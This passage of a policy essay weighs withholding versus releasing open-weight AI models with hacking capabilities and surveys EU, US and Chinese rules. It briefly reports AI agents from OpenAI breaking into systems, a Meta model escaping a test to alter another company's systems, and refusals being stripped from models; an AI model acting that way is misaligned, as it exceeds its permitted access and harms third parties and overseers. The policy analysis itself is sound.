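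The present lag suggests that withholding the weights of the best closed model delays the arrival of open-weight models with comparable cybersecurity capabilities by about four to seven months. For a developer only slightly ahead of other open-weight models, the delay may be weeks.

### The case for open release

Advocates of open weights argue that restrictions also take tools away from defenders. Users can run an open model on their own premises when sensitive data can't leave, and its developer can't withdraw it or change how it behaves. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards stopped the leading US models from helping. This is a clear case of an open-weight model doing defensive work that closed models refused, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face needed a model with its refusals removed. Truth on the Market's *Open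 Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more broadly that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

Another argument concerns international competition. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down US development of open-weight models would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese ones. Most of them can't build a leading model, and many can't afford to depend on closed services. Partly for this reason, Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Some signatories would lose business under such restrictions. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models.

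These are good arguments against banning open-weight models in general, but they are much weaker against delaying or withholding one unusually dangerous model, because people who want a private, adaptable system can use a slightly older one. The risk that users will switch to a Chinese model is also smaller when the Chinese developer delays its own release, as Z.ai did.

### Securing systems instead

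Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable, and he thinks the debate about who should have powerful hacking models is largely over. He argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and that the Ethiopian case shows how hard it is to tell criminal requests from legitimate security work without knowing who is asking and why. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

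The US government has started some of the work needed to secure systems. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to speed up the defence of federal systems, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where companies can coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

This approach suits cybersecurity because a repaired flaw is no longer useful against anyone who has installed the fix. The fix protects against open models, closed models and human hackers. The approach is less convincing for biology. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA as one way to make society more resilient, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

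Even in cybersecurity, where defenders can secure the systems under threat, release decisions matter because repairs take time. Keeping the most capable models hosted for a while gives defenders some of that time. If they need a year to secure important systems, a few extra months help, even when everyone expects the weights to become public eventually.

### Rules in the EU, the US and China

In the European Union, the strictest duties for general-purpose models also apply to models released under an open licence. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, the developer of an open model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable of large-scale harm, has to evaluate it, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards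 and documentation before release because monitoring an open model afterwards is difficult. Adversarial tests that use only prompts would still miss behaviour that tampering can bring out.

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals from a highly capable model might qualify because it raises the risk, even though the model's capabilities stay much the same. An anonymous uploader is unlikely to comply with a provider's duties.

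The US system is voluntary. In its June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House asked agencies to design a framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. The order rules out using this framework to create compulsory licences and doesn't mention open weights.

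Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so its treatment of open models is known only from press reports. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it exempts them. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that government advisers told companies the exemption applied for the time being. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models may face review later if their capabilities jump.

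In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that exempting open-weight models makes the review depend on a business decision. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which could exempt that version from the review a closed one would face.

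Some people defend the exemption by arguing that reviewing safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. A stronger reply is that removable safeguards make it more important to test what a model can do without them, so an exemption for open weights leaves out the models for which that test matters most.

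MacCarthy would ban models that fail their assessments and enforce the ban through platforms such as Hugging Face and the companies that rent out computing power. This could work fairly well for very large models, which few people can run at home, but it would do little about a small model that people have already saved. He accepts that the ban would also need cooperation from other countries, particularly China.

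The US government has more power over hosted models than over open-weight ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. No developer could disable the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

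US officials have also discussed sanctions on Chinese developers, whom they accuse of training models on the outputs of American ones. By mid-October the government had not put any of them on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over this accusation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

Chinese rules may influence what people can download more than the US framework does, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous capabilities. TC260, a national standards committee, has since called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared safety rules, tell users about the risks and specify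 prohibited uses. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on AI technology, whose effect on open models could depend on how the final version treats the publication of weights.
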